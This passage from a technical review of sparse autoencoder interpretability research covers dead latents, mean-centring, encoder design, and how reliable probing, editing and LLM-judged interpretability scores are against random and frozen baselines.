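Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that sparse probing improved up to an L0 of about 200, while Huang and colleagues found that sensitivity was already falling between 32 and 64. Both results can be right, because sparse probing concerns whether latents point in the right directions and help to detect labelled concepts, while sensitivity concerns whether the same latents stay active when the wording changes.

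The trade-off in *SynthSAEBench* suggests how the two are related. At a low L0, a latent fires only where it has a high score, and it is likely to fire again when the text is paraphrased. At a higher L0, it also fires on weaker cases. Some of these are real occurrences that it missed at the lower L0, so recall rises, but their scores are closer to the cutoff, so a paraphrase can more easily stop the latent from firing.

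The models also differ in size, with 768 dimensions per activation in GPT-2 small, 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B and 2,048 in Llama-3.2-1B. If smaller models have fewer features active at once, 128 could be too high for GPT-2 even though 200 is about right for the other two. Neither study tests this. A direct test would measure *c*dec, sparse probing and sensitivity on the same SAEs, using single-token activations.

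In both studies, reconstruction error kept falling while some other property got worse. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends treating reconstruction, sparsity, the ability to distinguish concepts and the effect on the language model's loss as separate outcomes.

Both studies also identify the cutoff as a problem, but giving each latent its own threshold does not fully solve it. In a public JumpReLU SAE for Gemma-2-9B, 62% of the active latents closest to their thresholds switched off when the input was paraphrased, compared with 1.5% of those furthest above them. In *SynthSAEBench*, JumpReLU was slightly worse than BatchTopK at high L0, the opposite of the result on Gemma-2-2B.

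### Whether language models have a true L0

The synthetic datasets have a true L0 because each feature is clearly either present or absent. In a language model, a feature's strength might fall gradually to zero, in which case the number of active features would depend on the threshold for counting a feature as active. *SynthSAEBench* tested varying feature strengths and found that F1 fell for every SAE design when the strengths varied widely, probably because weak features are hard to distinguish from overlap between other features.

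The count also depends on whether a combination such as "blue square" is one feature or two. Under the pragmatic view, neither count is the true one. For features that lie on manifolds, a higher L0 can have a drawback that sparse probing does not measure. Bhalla and colleagues found mostly dilution in a range of L0 values that includes 200.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso limited their argument to features that are single directions, and tested three layers in two small language models. The harm from a very low L0 is the finding most likely to generalize, because it appeared in both models and follows from correlations between features, which are common in language. The L0 value of 200 is less certain. It applies to SAEs with 32,768 latents, and their argument implies that a wider SAE should need a higher L0. It is therefore not an estimate of how many features a language model uses on a token.

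## Why some dictionary entries never fire

Some of an SAE's latents may never fire, so researchers often report the number of live latents as well as the width. This number depends on how the SAE was initialised, how its inputs were preprocessed and whether training included an auxiliary loss. It also depends on the window used to define a dead latent.

### How the window changes the count

If a latent fires on each token independently with probability 1 in 5 million, the chance that it never fires in *W* tokens is about exp(−*W*/5,000,000). This is 82% for 1 million tokens and 14% for 10 million.

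Published windows for deciding whether a latent is dead differ by a factor of 100. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) evaluates SAEs on 100,000 examples, and during training it counts a latent as dead after it stays silent for 256,000 examples. *Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) and *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) both use a training window of 10 million examples.

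| Study | Window | Chance that the latent counts as dead |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and colleagues, evaluation | 100,000 | 98% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, training | 164,000 | 97% |
| Simon and colleagues, training | 256,000 | 95% |
| *SynthSAEBench*, evaluation | 1 million | 82% |
| Gao and colleagues, Naihin and Stambler, Li, training | 10 million | 14% |

In real text, a latent's firings come in clusters. A latent for a rare surname may fire 20 times in one document and then not fire again for millions of tokens, so a short window is more likely to miss it than if its firings were evenly spread.

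### How a large average activation silences latents

With the same SAE design, Simon and colleagues found almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures. They traced the difference to dimensions of the activation that are large and nearly constant across inputs. If μ is the average activation, a latent's pre-activation at the start of training, when all biases are zero, has two parts:

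$$w_i \cdot x = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu)$$

A large, nearly constant input dimension can keep a latent from ever firing. Suppose one dimension is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A latent with a weight of +0.01 on the large dimension always gets about +10 from it, while the rest of the input typically contributes about 1 in either direction, so the latent fires on every input. A latent with a weight of −0.01 gets about −10 and never fires.

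The severity of the problem depends on the ratio

$$\gamma = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|}$$

where σ lists the standard deviation of each dimension. The share of latents that are dead before training follows in four steps:

1. Encoder directions start as random unit vectors. Across latents, the constant part is therefore roughly normally distributed, with a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√*d* in *d* dimensions.
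2. For a single latent, the varying part is roughly normal across inputs, with a standard deviation of ‖σ‖/√*d*.
3. Over *N* inputs, the largest varying part is about *C* standard deviations, where *C* = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) and Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*. For *N* = 100,000, *C* is 4.26.
4. A latent never rises above zero if its constant part is below −*C*‖σ‖/√*d*. Dividing by the standard deviation in step 1 turns this limit into −*C*/γ.

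The share of latents that ReLU silences is therefore

$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

In a TopK SAE, a latent must also be among the *k* largest of *n*. When γ is large, nearly the same *k* latents have the largest pre-activations on every input, so the cutoff hardly moves. It lies *t* = Φ⁻¹(1 − *k*/*n*) standard deviations above zero on the scale of step 1, which gives

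$$P(\text{dead by TopK}) \approx \Phi\left(t - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

For *k* = 64 and 8,192 latents, *t* is 2.42. If γ = 5, then *C*/γ is 0.85. ReLU then silences Φ(−0.85), or about 20%, of latents, and TopK silences Φ(1.57), or about 94%, including those that ReLU silences. As γ grows, the ReLU share approaches 50% and the TopK share approaches 99.2%.

In this case, the length of the evaluation window has little effect on the share of dead latents. At γ = 5, increasing *N* from 10,000 to 1 million lowers the ReLU share only from 23% to 17%. Dictionary width has a larger effect. With *k* = 64, the TopK formula predicts about 480 live latents out of 8,192 and 810 out of 65,536, so an eightfold increase in width less than doubles the number that can fire at the start of training.

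#### Testing the prediction

Simon and colleagues compared γ with the share of latents dead at the start for 454 combinations of model and layer. The rank correlation was 0.89 for TopK and 0.82 for ReLU, with no fitted parameters. Only 87 combinations came from language models, all of them small, and the rest came from vision, protein and genomic models.

γ was measured after scaling activations to a common length, because an activation's length does not affect which latents rank highest on it. The scaling matters for some models. Without it, the correlation within one large vision model was −0.61. The ReLU formula predicts too many dead latents where activations have occasional extreme values. In one layer of a protein model, the largest varying part was typically 8 standard deviations instead of 4.3, enough to make some latents fire that the formula counts as dead.

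### Recovery and mean-centring

Some of these latents revive during training. In synthetic data with γ = 20, latents that were positive but below the TopK cutoff revived within about 200,000 steps, as the latents above them began to fire less strongly. Latents that were always negative revived only as the SAE's bias approached the average activation, and none of them revived when Simon and colleagues froze the bias. The bias changes slowly because its updates, unlike those to the encoder weights, do not grow with the size of the input. With γ at 30 or more, 75% to 90% of latents were still dead after 2 million steps.

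Mean-centring avoids the wait by subtracting the average activation before training or, equivalently, initialising the bias to that average, so the constant part of every pre-activation is zero. On AlphaFold3, this cut the share of dead latents at the start of training from 98% to under 5%. On one layer of the protein model ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead after training without centring, and almost none were dead with it. Centring changed little for GPT-2 and Pythia, which have a low γ.

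The choice of centre can matter more than whether to centre at all. ModernBERT, a language model that fills in masked words, produces very long activations on a few tokens, which pull the mean away from the typical activation. At layer 16, 55% of latents were dead at the start without centring, and 89% were dead after subtracting the mean. None were dead after subtracting the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all activations.

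Many latents can stay dead after centring if the activations vary mostly in very few directions. In the genomic model Evo1, four of 4,096 directions account for 99% of the variance, and only latents that point along them reach the top *k*. After centring, 73% of latents were still dead at the start of training. Rescaling all directions to equal variance revived them, but it also changes the loss, because errors in low-variance directions then count as much as errors in high-variance ones.

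### Conflicting results on language models

Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead latents on all three language models they tried, GPT-2, Pythia-410M and ModernBERT-Large. Li found a similar result on two layers of Pythia-70M. In eight runs with centred activations and 16,384 latents, no checkpoint had more than three dead latents. None were dead at 20 or 51 million activations, so the auxiliary loss was off at those points, but it may have been on between checkpoints.

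Naihin and Stambler found the opposite on larger models. They trained BatchTopK SAEs on 50 million tokens without an auxiliary loss, using both a standard encoder and a "cosine" encoder that depends less on the activation's length.

| Language model and layer | Width | Dead, standard | Dead, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 7 | 9,216 | 54% | 0.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | 9,216 | 69% | 0.0% |
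| Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | 9,216 | 60% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 9 | 16,384 | 61% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 16,384 | 83% | 72% |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 27 | 16,384 | 78% | 28% |

With the auxiliary loss restored, almost no latents were dead in either kind of SAE.

A large average activation is an unlikely cause, because this recipe already starts the bias at the geometric median. Different definitions of a dead latent don't explain the conflict either, because Naihin and Stambler use a longer window than Simon and colleagues, and a longer window should give fewer dead latents.

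Width may explain part of the difference. On layer 27 of Qwen3-8B, tripling the width raised the share of dead latents from 77% to 89%, so the number of live latents grew only from about 3,700 to 5,200. But the Gemma SAEs had barely more latents than the 8,192 that Simon and colleagues used, and more than half of the Gemma latents still died.

Training length also differed, at 50 million tokens versus about 410 million. But even after 500 million tokens on layer 27 of Qwen3-8B, the cosine SAE had 2.39 times as many live latents as the standard one. The cosine SAE had only 16,384 latents in total, so the standard SAE had at most about 6,900 live ones, and at least 58% of its latents were dead.

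The learning rate may also explain some dead latents, because a rate that is too high can kill latents even when all of them are live at the start. Simon and colleagues tried rates from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ and kept the SAE with the lowest reconstruction error, while Naihin and Stambler used 5 × 10⁻⁵. However, Li used a single rate of 10⁻⁴ and the same width as the Qwen SAEs, and had no dead latents after a similar number of tokens.

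A search over learning rates is not always necessary. The language model and the initial encoder may also matter. Naihin and Stambler list a starting scale for the standard encoder that is a tenth of the decoder's, so an update of a given size changes the relative lengths of the encoder's rows more than it would at a larger scale. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time on the same model.

### Why the length of encoder directions matters

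A standard encoder's score for a latent, before adding the bias, is ‖*w*‖‖*x*‖cos(*x*, *w*). It rises with the length of the activation and the length of the encoder direction, as well as with how closely the two align. Naihin and Stambler argue that the activation's length should count for less, because many language models rescale activations before each layer reads them. Their cosine encoder uses

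$$s_i = e^b\,\|x\|^a \cos(x, w_i) + b_{enc,i}$$

where *x* is the activation after subtracting the decoder bias, and *a* and *b* are learned. With *a* = 1, length counts fully, and with *a* = 0 it does not count at all. For example, an activation of length 100 with a cosine of 0.2 gets a standard score of 20, while one of length 20 with a cosine of 0.8 gets only 16. At *a* = 0.26, the value learned on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, the better-aligned activation scores more than twice as high as the other.

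When an SAE selects latents separately for each token, the lengths of the encoder directions can affect which latents are selected, but the activation's length cannot, because it multiplies every latent's score equally. On that layer, 92% of the latents in a standard TopK SAE were dead after 50 million tokens, even with the auxiliary loss. Fixing all encoder directions at unit length lowered this to 81%, and the cosine encoder lowered it to 6%. For AbsTopK, which also allows strong negative activations, unit-length directions alone lowered the share of dead latents from 92% to zero. Naihin and Stambler conclude that a few latents with long encoder directions fill most of the top-K slots, so the others receive no gradient.

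### How the auxiliary loss works

Dead latents receive no gradient from the main loss, so the auxiliary loss trains them to reconstruct the error left by the selected latents:

$$L_{aux} = \Big\|\sum_{j \in T} z_j d_j - (x - \hat{x})\Big\|^2$$

*T* contains the dead latents with the largest pre-activations on the token, and ReLU sets any negative values to zero. Training treats the error *x* − *x̂* as fixed, so this loss does not directly change the latents used to compute *x̂*. The maximum size of *T* is another training choice. Li uses 256 latents, and Naihin and Stambler use 2,048.

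Suppose the live latents reconstruct *x* = (3, 1) as (3, 0), leaving an error of (0, 1). A dead latent with decoder direction (0.6, 0.8) and a pre-activation of 0.5 contributes (0.3, 0.4), which gives an auxiliary loss of 0.45. The gradient turns the latent's decoder direction towards (0, 1) and raises its pre-activation, so the latent is more likely to be selected later.

If a latent's pre-activation is negative on every input, ReLU zeroes its gradient and the auxiliary loss can't revive the latent. This explains why the loss fails when γ is very high. At moderate γ, it still helps by preventing more latents from dying. Simon and colleagues found that as the SAE learns the average activation, the pre-activations of many latents fall, and some drop below zero permanently. The auxiliary loss keeps more of them positive during this phase. With this loss, about 25% of latents on the ESM3 layer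 were dead.

The training window determines which latents count as dead and therefore receive the auxiliary loss. With a window of 256,000 tokens, a latent that correctly represents a feature found once in five million tokens counts as dead almost all the time. The auxiliary loss may then pull it away from that feature and towards more common errors.

#### Dead latents at low L0

The auxiliary loss did not keep all latents from dying in *SynthSAEBench*, where the true features are known. At an L0 of 15, the lowest value tested, the number of dead latents rose in BatchTopK SAEs and rose more in Matryoshka SAEs. Computing a separate auxiliary loss for each of the Matryoshka SAE's nested dictionaries reduced the number of dead latents, but some remained. L1 SAEs did not have this problem if the sparsity penalty increased gradually during training.

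Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that these latents are dead because the SAEs settle into poor local minima. Rare features cannot explain the dead latents. The rarest feature in the benchmark has a target frequency of 0.05%, so it should occur about 500 times in the million evaluation samples, and a latent that detected it well would almost certainly fire.

### Whether the extra live latents are useful

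Keeping more latents alive helped on ESM3. Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 known biological concepts had at least one latent that detected them well. An ordinary SAE with 8,192 latents captured 73, and a centred one of the same width captured 127. Even a centred SAE with 2,048 latents captured 100.

Evidence from language models is mixed. Naihin and Stambler compared a standard SAE with a version of their cosine design, both trained without an auxiliary loss. The standard SAE had 3,529 live latents and the cosine SAE had 16,332. A language model rated about 80% of the latents sampled from each as interpretable, so the cosine SAE had about 4.5 times as many interpretable latents in total.

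In a test with AbsTopK, fixing the length of the encoder directions kept about 60,000 more latents alive and improved reconstruction, raising explained variance from 0.64 to 0.67. But the tested concepts did not become easier to detect, and sparse probing accuracy with a single latent fell slightly, from 0.690 to 0.668.

Two SAEs can have the same number of live latents but differ greatly in what those latents detect. The standard and cosine SAEs for layer 18 of Qwen3-8B both used 65,536 latents, 500 million training tokens and the auxiliary loss. Both had almost no dead latents, and each explained 77% of the variance. Averaged over three seeds, single-latent probing accuracy was 0.667 for the standard SAE and 0.813 for the cosine SAE.

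Most of the gap came from latents found in only one of the two SAEs. Naihin and Stambler matched 8,661 latents between the SAEs by decoder direction and by when they fired. Using only these latents reduced the gap from 14.9 to 2.0 percentage points in the one seed they examined. The standard SAE had another 55,789 live latents, and 86% of their firings were on the quarter of tokens with the longest activations. Adding these unmatched latents did not improve the standard SAE's accuracy with five latents, while adding the cosine SAE's unmatched latents improved its accuracy by 7.8 points.

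The standard SAE's unmatched latents may still represent something that the eight probing datasets do not cover. Naihin and Stambler did not track which latents the auxiliary loss had revived, so the revived latents may be no less useful than the others. The size of the cosine encoder's advantage is also uncertain. The paper reports probing accuracies of 0.530, 0.694 and 0.731 in different experiments for standard SAEs trained on 50 million tokens with the same stated settings. The cosine SAE scored 7 to 12 points higher in each experiment, but the standard SAE's own accuracy varied by 20 points between experiments.

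## What interpretability scores can and cannot detect

Counting live latents does not measure how useful they are, so researchers also score their interpretability. A high score means that a short description of a latent is enough to predict where it fires, but the latent may still not match anything the language model learned. To find out how much a score reveals about the model, several groups have scored SAEs after replacing some of the SAE's weights, or the language model's, with random numbers.

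### How a latent gets its score

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* follows the *SAEBench* procedure described earlier. GPT-4o-mini writes the description from up to 15 of the passages that activate the latent most strongly. A second copy acts as the judge on 100 test passages, 50 that activate the latent at varying strengths and 50 random ones that do not.

The test penalises descriptions that are too narrow much more than descriptions that are too broad. Suppose a latent fires only on the word "Paris", but its description is "European capitals". The judge labels all 50 active passages correctly. If two of the 50 inactive passages mention other European capitals, the judge gets those two wrong, and the score is (50 + 48)/100 = 0.98. The score stays high because random passages rarely mention other European capitals. Now suppose a latent fires on every European capital, but its description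 is "Paris" because its strongest passages all mention Paris. If 20 of the 50 active passages mention Paris, the judge misses the other 30, and the score is (20 + 50)/100 = 0.70.

Scores also depend on the mix of test passages, so raw scores from different studies are hard to compare. Gerasimov and colleagues describe a test with 14 passages per latent, 12 chosen by activation and two at random. A judge that always says yes would score 0.86 on that test, compared with 0.5 on an even mix.

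The score depends only on where the latent fires and how easy those places are to describe. The procedure does not use the latent's decoder direction or the language model's output.

### SAEs trained on random language models

In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues ran the first tests against a null baseline, comparing SAE latents with random directions in the same activations and with directions from two standard statistical methods. The SAE latents scored much higher in early layers, but their advantage shrank with depth and was minimal in the last layer.

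Those random directions came from no training at all. A harder test is to train an ordinary SAE on a language model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with four variants:

- **Random weights throughout.** They redrew every weight from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix it replaced.
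- **Random weights, trained embeddings.** They kept the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output, and redrew everything else.
- **Step 0.** They used the published weights from before Pythia's training began.
- **Control.** They kept the trained model but gave each token a fresh random vector every time it occurred, so two occurrences of the same word had nothing in common at the input.

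The TopK SAEs were trained on 100 million tokens, with 64 latents per dimension and *k* = 32. Heap and colleagues scored 100 latents from each SAE, using Llama 3.1 70B both to describe the latents and to act as judge. In their main test, called fuzzing, the judge must distinguish examples with markers around the tokens on which the latent fires from examples with markers around the wrong tokens. The score is the probability that the judge rates a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

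On Pythia-6.9B, scores for the trained model and the three random models overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained one, but this gap narrowed as model size increased. This may explain why an earlier Anthropic study of one-layer models found that scores separated trained from random weights quite well. Explained variance was also more similar between the trained and random models than between either and the control.

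#### Why random models have interpretable latents

A random network still gives each word a consistent representation. If the input to a layer is a sparse sum of directions, multiplying it by any matrix *W* gives another sparse sum with the same coefficients:

$$x = \sum_i z_i d_i \quad\Rightarrow\quad Wx = \sum_i z_i\,(W d_i)$$

If each *d*ᵢ stands for a word, an SAE can learn a latent for that word from either the matrix's inputs or its outputs. The control removes this structure, because its words have no fixed directions.

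Random networks may also add sparse structure. When Heap and colleagues passed word vectors or Gaussian noise through a small random network, SAEs could reconstruct the outputs more sparsely than the inputs. They leave open which of the two effects matters more in a full language model.

A high score can be accurate without reflecting anything the model learned. A description such as "the word 'papers'" correctly predicts where a latent fires, but the pattern it describes was already in the text.

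#### Where the models differed

To look for differences that the average score missed, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. They used the entropy

$$H = -\sum_v \pi(v) \log \pi(v)$$

where π(*v*) is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token *v* in its strongest passages. A latent that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0. One whose activation divides equally between two tokens has 0.69, and one that covers 20 tokens equally has 3.0.

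In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise this way. For example, a latent in the middle of the step-0 Pythia-6.9B fired on the word "trainers" whether it meant people who train others or shoes.

Entropy is more informative when combined with interpretability scores, because high entropy alone does not identify abstract latents. The control had high entropy and very low scores. In the random models, latents that fired on many different tokens tended to score poorly. The trained model also had latents with both high entropy and high scores, meaning that a short description could capture why they fired on varied words. These latents are better candidates for something learned, but an average over 100 latents hides them if most of the sample responds to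 single words.

### Whether steady scores are a good sign

Interpretability scores often change little when researchers change the SAE's size. On Pythia-160M, scores stayed about the same when Heap and colleagues varied the number of latents per dimension from 16 to 128 and compared *k* = 16 with *k* = 32. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports average scores of 0.820 for a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents and 0.839 for one with about 65,000.

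A larger dictionary can change a lot without affecting the score, so this result doesn't establish that SAEs find equally good latents at every width. If a "starts with L" latent splits into one for capital L and another for lowercase l, each is as easy to describe as the original. Absorption also barely lowers the score. Suppose a latent fires on words that start with S except "short", and its description is "words that start with S". The judge is wrong only on passages that contain "short" and no other word that starts with S, where the description predicts that the latent fires but it doesn't. One such passage among 100 would lower the score by 0.01.

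In a more extreme case, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-1B with only two latents per dimension and *k* = 4. Explained variance and loss recovered were clearly worse than in their standard SAEs, but the interpretability scores were similar. Similar scores are therefore weak evidence that the latents have stayed the same.

The score does detect severe failures. It fell almost to chance level for the control, and it was much lower in the later layers of Pythia-1B when the SAE had been trained on only 1 million tokens.

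### Freezing part of the SAE

The experiments in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* use a trained language model and restrict the SAE instead. They compare fully trained SAEs with three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder.** The decoder directions keep their random starting values, and the encoder trains normally.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
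- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder directions keep their random starting values, and only the thresholds and the decoder train.

The main setting is layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and 500 million tokens of web text. For BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, the best baseline scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. On sparse probing with one latent, the baseline scored 0.69 and the trained SAE scored 0.72. On causal editing, they scored 0.73 and 0.72, respectively.

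The editing test, RAVEL, measures whether editing latents can change one fact without disturbing others. Researchers replace some of the latent activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score is the average of the rate at which the target fact changes and the rate at which the other facts stay the same.

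The headline interpretability and editing figures come from the soft-frozen decoder baseline, and the headline probing figure comes from the frozen decoder baseline. The table gives averages over three seeds, using for each baseline the better of two ways of drawing the random directions.

| BatchTopK SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
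| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No baseline comes close to the trained SAE on every measure. The frozen encoder did poorly on interpretability, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. The study repeated the comparison on a second layer of Gemma and on Llama 3 8B, with both BatchTopK and JumpReLU. The trained SAE was significantly better than the baseline in 21 of 30 comparisons for single-latent probing, 20 of 30 for editing and all 30 for explained variance. Saying that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is therefore too strong, although the gaps are often small.

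On the second Gemma layer and on Llama, the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on the editing test. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would leave every other fact alone but never change the target. The test therefore had little effect to detect, and a baseline at 0.49 is close to both the trained SAEs and an edit that does nothing.

#### How random the soft-frozen decoder is

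The soft-frozen decoder gives the most striking results, but its cosine floor of 0.8 still lets training change the decoder directions considerably. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction has a perpendicular component of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6, which training can turn toward a feature. Because a random starting direction is nearly perpendicular to any particular feature, a latent can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with that feature. Without training, even the closest of 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.09 with the feature.

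The sum of several latents can also align with a feature more closely than any one of them does. Suppose ten latents each have a cosine of 0.6 with the same feature and fire together at equal strength. Their contributions along the feature add up to 6. The remaining parts, each of length 0.8, point in random directions and add up to only about 2.5, so the sum has a cosine of about 0.92 with the feature.

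The paper calculates that the chance of any allowed direction coinciding exactly with a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but a latent can be useful without an exact match. The baseline's encoder also trains without restriction, so its latents can learn to fire in the right places. Interpretability and probing scores depend only on where latents fire, so good scores on both are not surprising.

Stricter floors are more informative. A floor of 0.95 limits the perpendicular component to 0.31. With that floor, explained variance fell to 0.691, but the editing score was still 0.681 and the single-latent probing score was 0.637. When the decoder was frozen, the editing score dropped to 0.554, close to the score of an edit that does nothing. The editing test on this layer therefore depends on learned decoder directions, though a small amount of learning seems to be enough.

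#### How precise the interpretability comparison is

The scores of 0.87 and 0.90 come from a single run with 200 latents per SAE, and the body of the paper gives 0.88 instead of 0.87. When Chanin scored 200 latents of a Gemma Scope SAE three times, the results had a standard deviation of 0.010. If the same holds here, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.014 from sampling alone, and the observed gap of 0.02 or 0.03 is not much larger. The experiment shows that a restricted SAE can have very interpretable latents, but not whether the trained SAE's latents are slightly more interpretable.

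#### Recovery of known features

A synthetic test in the same paper shows how little reconstruction can reveal. Each activation was the sum of about 20 directions from a set of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20 to match the data, so neither setting could explain any failure.

When all features were equally common, each present in one sample out of 160, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about two-thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. In the BatchTopK SAE, three of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. With the mix of common and rare features described earlier, TopK recovered 43%. Rarity can explain TopK's decline, but not why the other three SAEs failed when all features were equally common.

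Part of the failure may come from the training recipe. On the *SynthSAEBench* data, the same three designs had an average cosine of 0.31 to 0.50 between each true feature and its nearest latent. Chanin trained five SAE designs, including these three, on the same data with the benchmark's recommended settings, and their average cosine was 0.56 to 0.79. The two ranges are not fully comparable, because Chanin's averages include only features matched to a latent. TopK's advantage also disappeared on Gemma, where its frozen versions came about as close to the trained SAE as the other designs' frozen versions did.

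### Damaged SAEs and a perfect one

A good metric should give a damaged SAE a lower score than the original. Chanin tested six *SAEBench* metrics this way on a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents. One control had a shuffled decoder, so each latent fired exactly as before but added a different latent's direction. The other had random weights throughout and a threshold that kept L0 at the original value of about 125.

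Two of the metrics involve removing latents. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that confuses two concepts, such as profession and gender. It removes the latents most associated with the unwanted concept and measures how much the confusion decreases. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents for one class and measures whether the classifier for that class loses more accuracy than the classifiers for other classes.

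| Metric | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Sparse probing, 3 datasets, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Sparse probing, larger suite, five latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Editing (RAVEL) | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, ten latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, ten latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The interpretability score and both probing scores did not detect the shuffled decoder at all. This is expected because these tests never use the decoder, which also helps explain why the frozen decoder did well on probing. The editing and SCR scores fell sharply. The TPP score also fell, from 0.046 to 0.004, but this is weaker evidence that TPP works because repeated tests of the undamaged SAE had a standard deviation of 0.029.

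The fully random SAE did worse than the original on all six metrics. But a researcher who compared its probing accuracy of about 0.74 only with guessing could mistake it for a weak but real result. With thousands of latents to choose from, some will correlate with a labelled concept by chance.

#### Ranking a perfect SAE

On synthetic data, researchers can also build an SAE that is correct by construction. Chanin built one with the true directions and exact activations of the 4,096 most common features in *SynthSAEBench* and compared it with 35 trained SAEs. The synthetic data contain no text, so this experiment could not test interpretability or editing scores.

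Of the three metrics the study could test, sparse probing correlated best with how well the trained SAEs' directions matched the true features. The rank correlation was between 0.48 and 0.87, depending on the task and the number of latents. But better SAEs had little room to score higher. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, although none had an average cosine above 0.79 with the true features.

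With ten latents removed, SCR scored the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 removed, better SAEs tended to get worse SCR scores, with a correlation of −0.64. TPP scores with ten latents removed had almost no correlation with the SAEs' true quality. On Gemma-2-2B, both metrics fell during training with 500 latents removed, which would imply that training makes SAEs worse. Chanin recommends against using either metric.

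Interpretability scores are lower for random weights and do not detect a shuffled decoder, but researchers have not been able to compare them with ground truth.

#### Telling recipes apart

A metric used to compare recipes must also vary more between recipes than between repeated runs of the same one. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma-2-2B, with three seeds each, varying how many nested dictionaries each training step used. Differences between the versions were clearly distinguishable from variation between seeds and checkpoints on only seven of 34 scores. Four of the seven measured reconstruction, two measured probing with one or five latents on the larger suite of 113 datasets, and one measured editing. The interpretability score was not among them. For single-latent probing on the smaller set of datasets, a different version ranked first with each seed.

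Repeating a test on the same SAE gives a lower bound on the noise in its scores. Chanin calculates that two scores, each from a single test, must differ by about 3.9 times the standard deviation of repeated tests for the difference to be reliable. For a public GPT-2 small SAE, that is a difference of about 0.012 for interpretability and 0.024 for single-latent probing.

These thresholds can help interpret the results for dictionaries that Gerasimov and colleagues built from recurring latents, also on GPT-2. The gain of 0.032 in interpretability is well above the threshold, but the gain of 0.017 in single-latent probing is not. Even a difference above the threshold may not be due to the recipe, because the thresholds don't account for variation between training seeds.

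### Scores of stable and unstable latents

Interpretability scores give some indication of whether a latent will reappear with another seed. Gerasimov and colleagues scored latents from one of their GPT-2 SAEs, using Qwen3-32B as both describer and judge. Stable latents scored higher overall and were about 4.5 times as likely as unstable ones to get a perfect score.

However, high scores were common among both stable and unstable latents. The analysis of wording covers 6,547 stable and 1,020 unstable latents with scores above 0.7. A typical run has about 8,550 stable and 1,600 unstable latents, so roughly 77% of stable latents and 64% of unstable ones scored above 0.7, assuming every latent was scored. A score above 0.7 therefore makes stability only slightly more likely. Whether the description is about spelling or meaning is a better guide to stability, as described earlier.

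Paulo and Belrose found the same tendency in their nine SAEs for Pythia-160M. The average score was 0.72, and latents shared by more runs scored higher on average. But a substantial number of latents found in only one run also had high scores.

Paulo and Belrose give examples from a comparison of two runs. One latent fires on definite articles and other words common in formal and legal language, and its description scores 0.91. The latent paired with it in the second run has a cosine similarity to it of only 0.27, and its vague description, about punctuation and short connecting words, scores 0.46. Paulo and Belrose selected pairs with a high score in one run and a low score in the other, so the examples show that such cases exist but not how common they are.

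An interpretability score concerns one latent in one SAE, so a good description of that latent does not show whether a second training run missed a feature or covered the same region of activation space with other latents.

### Seed agreement on a random GPT-2

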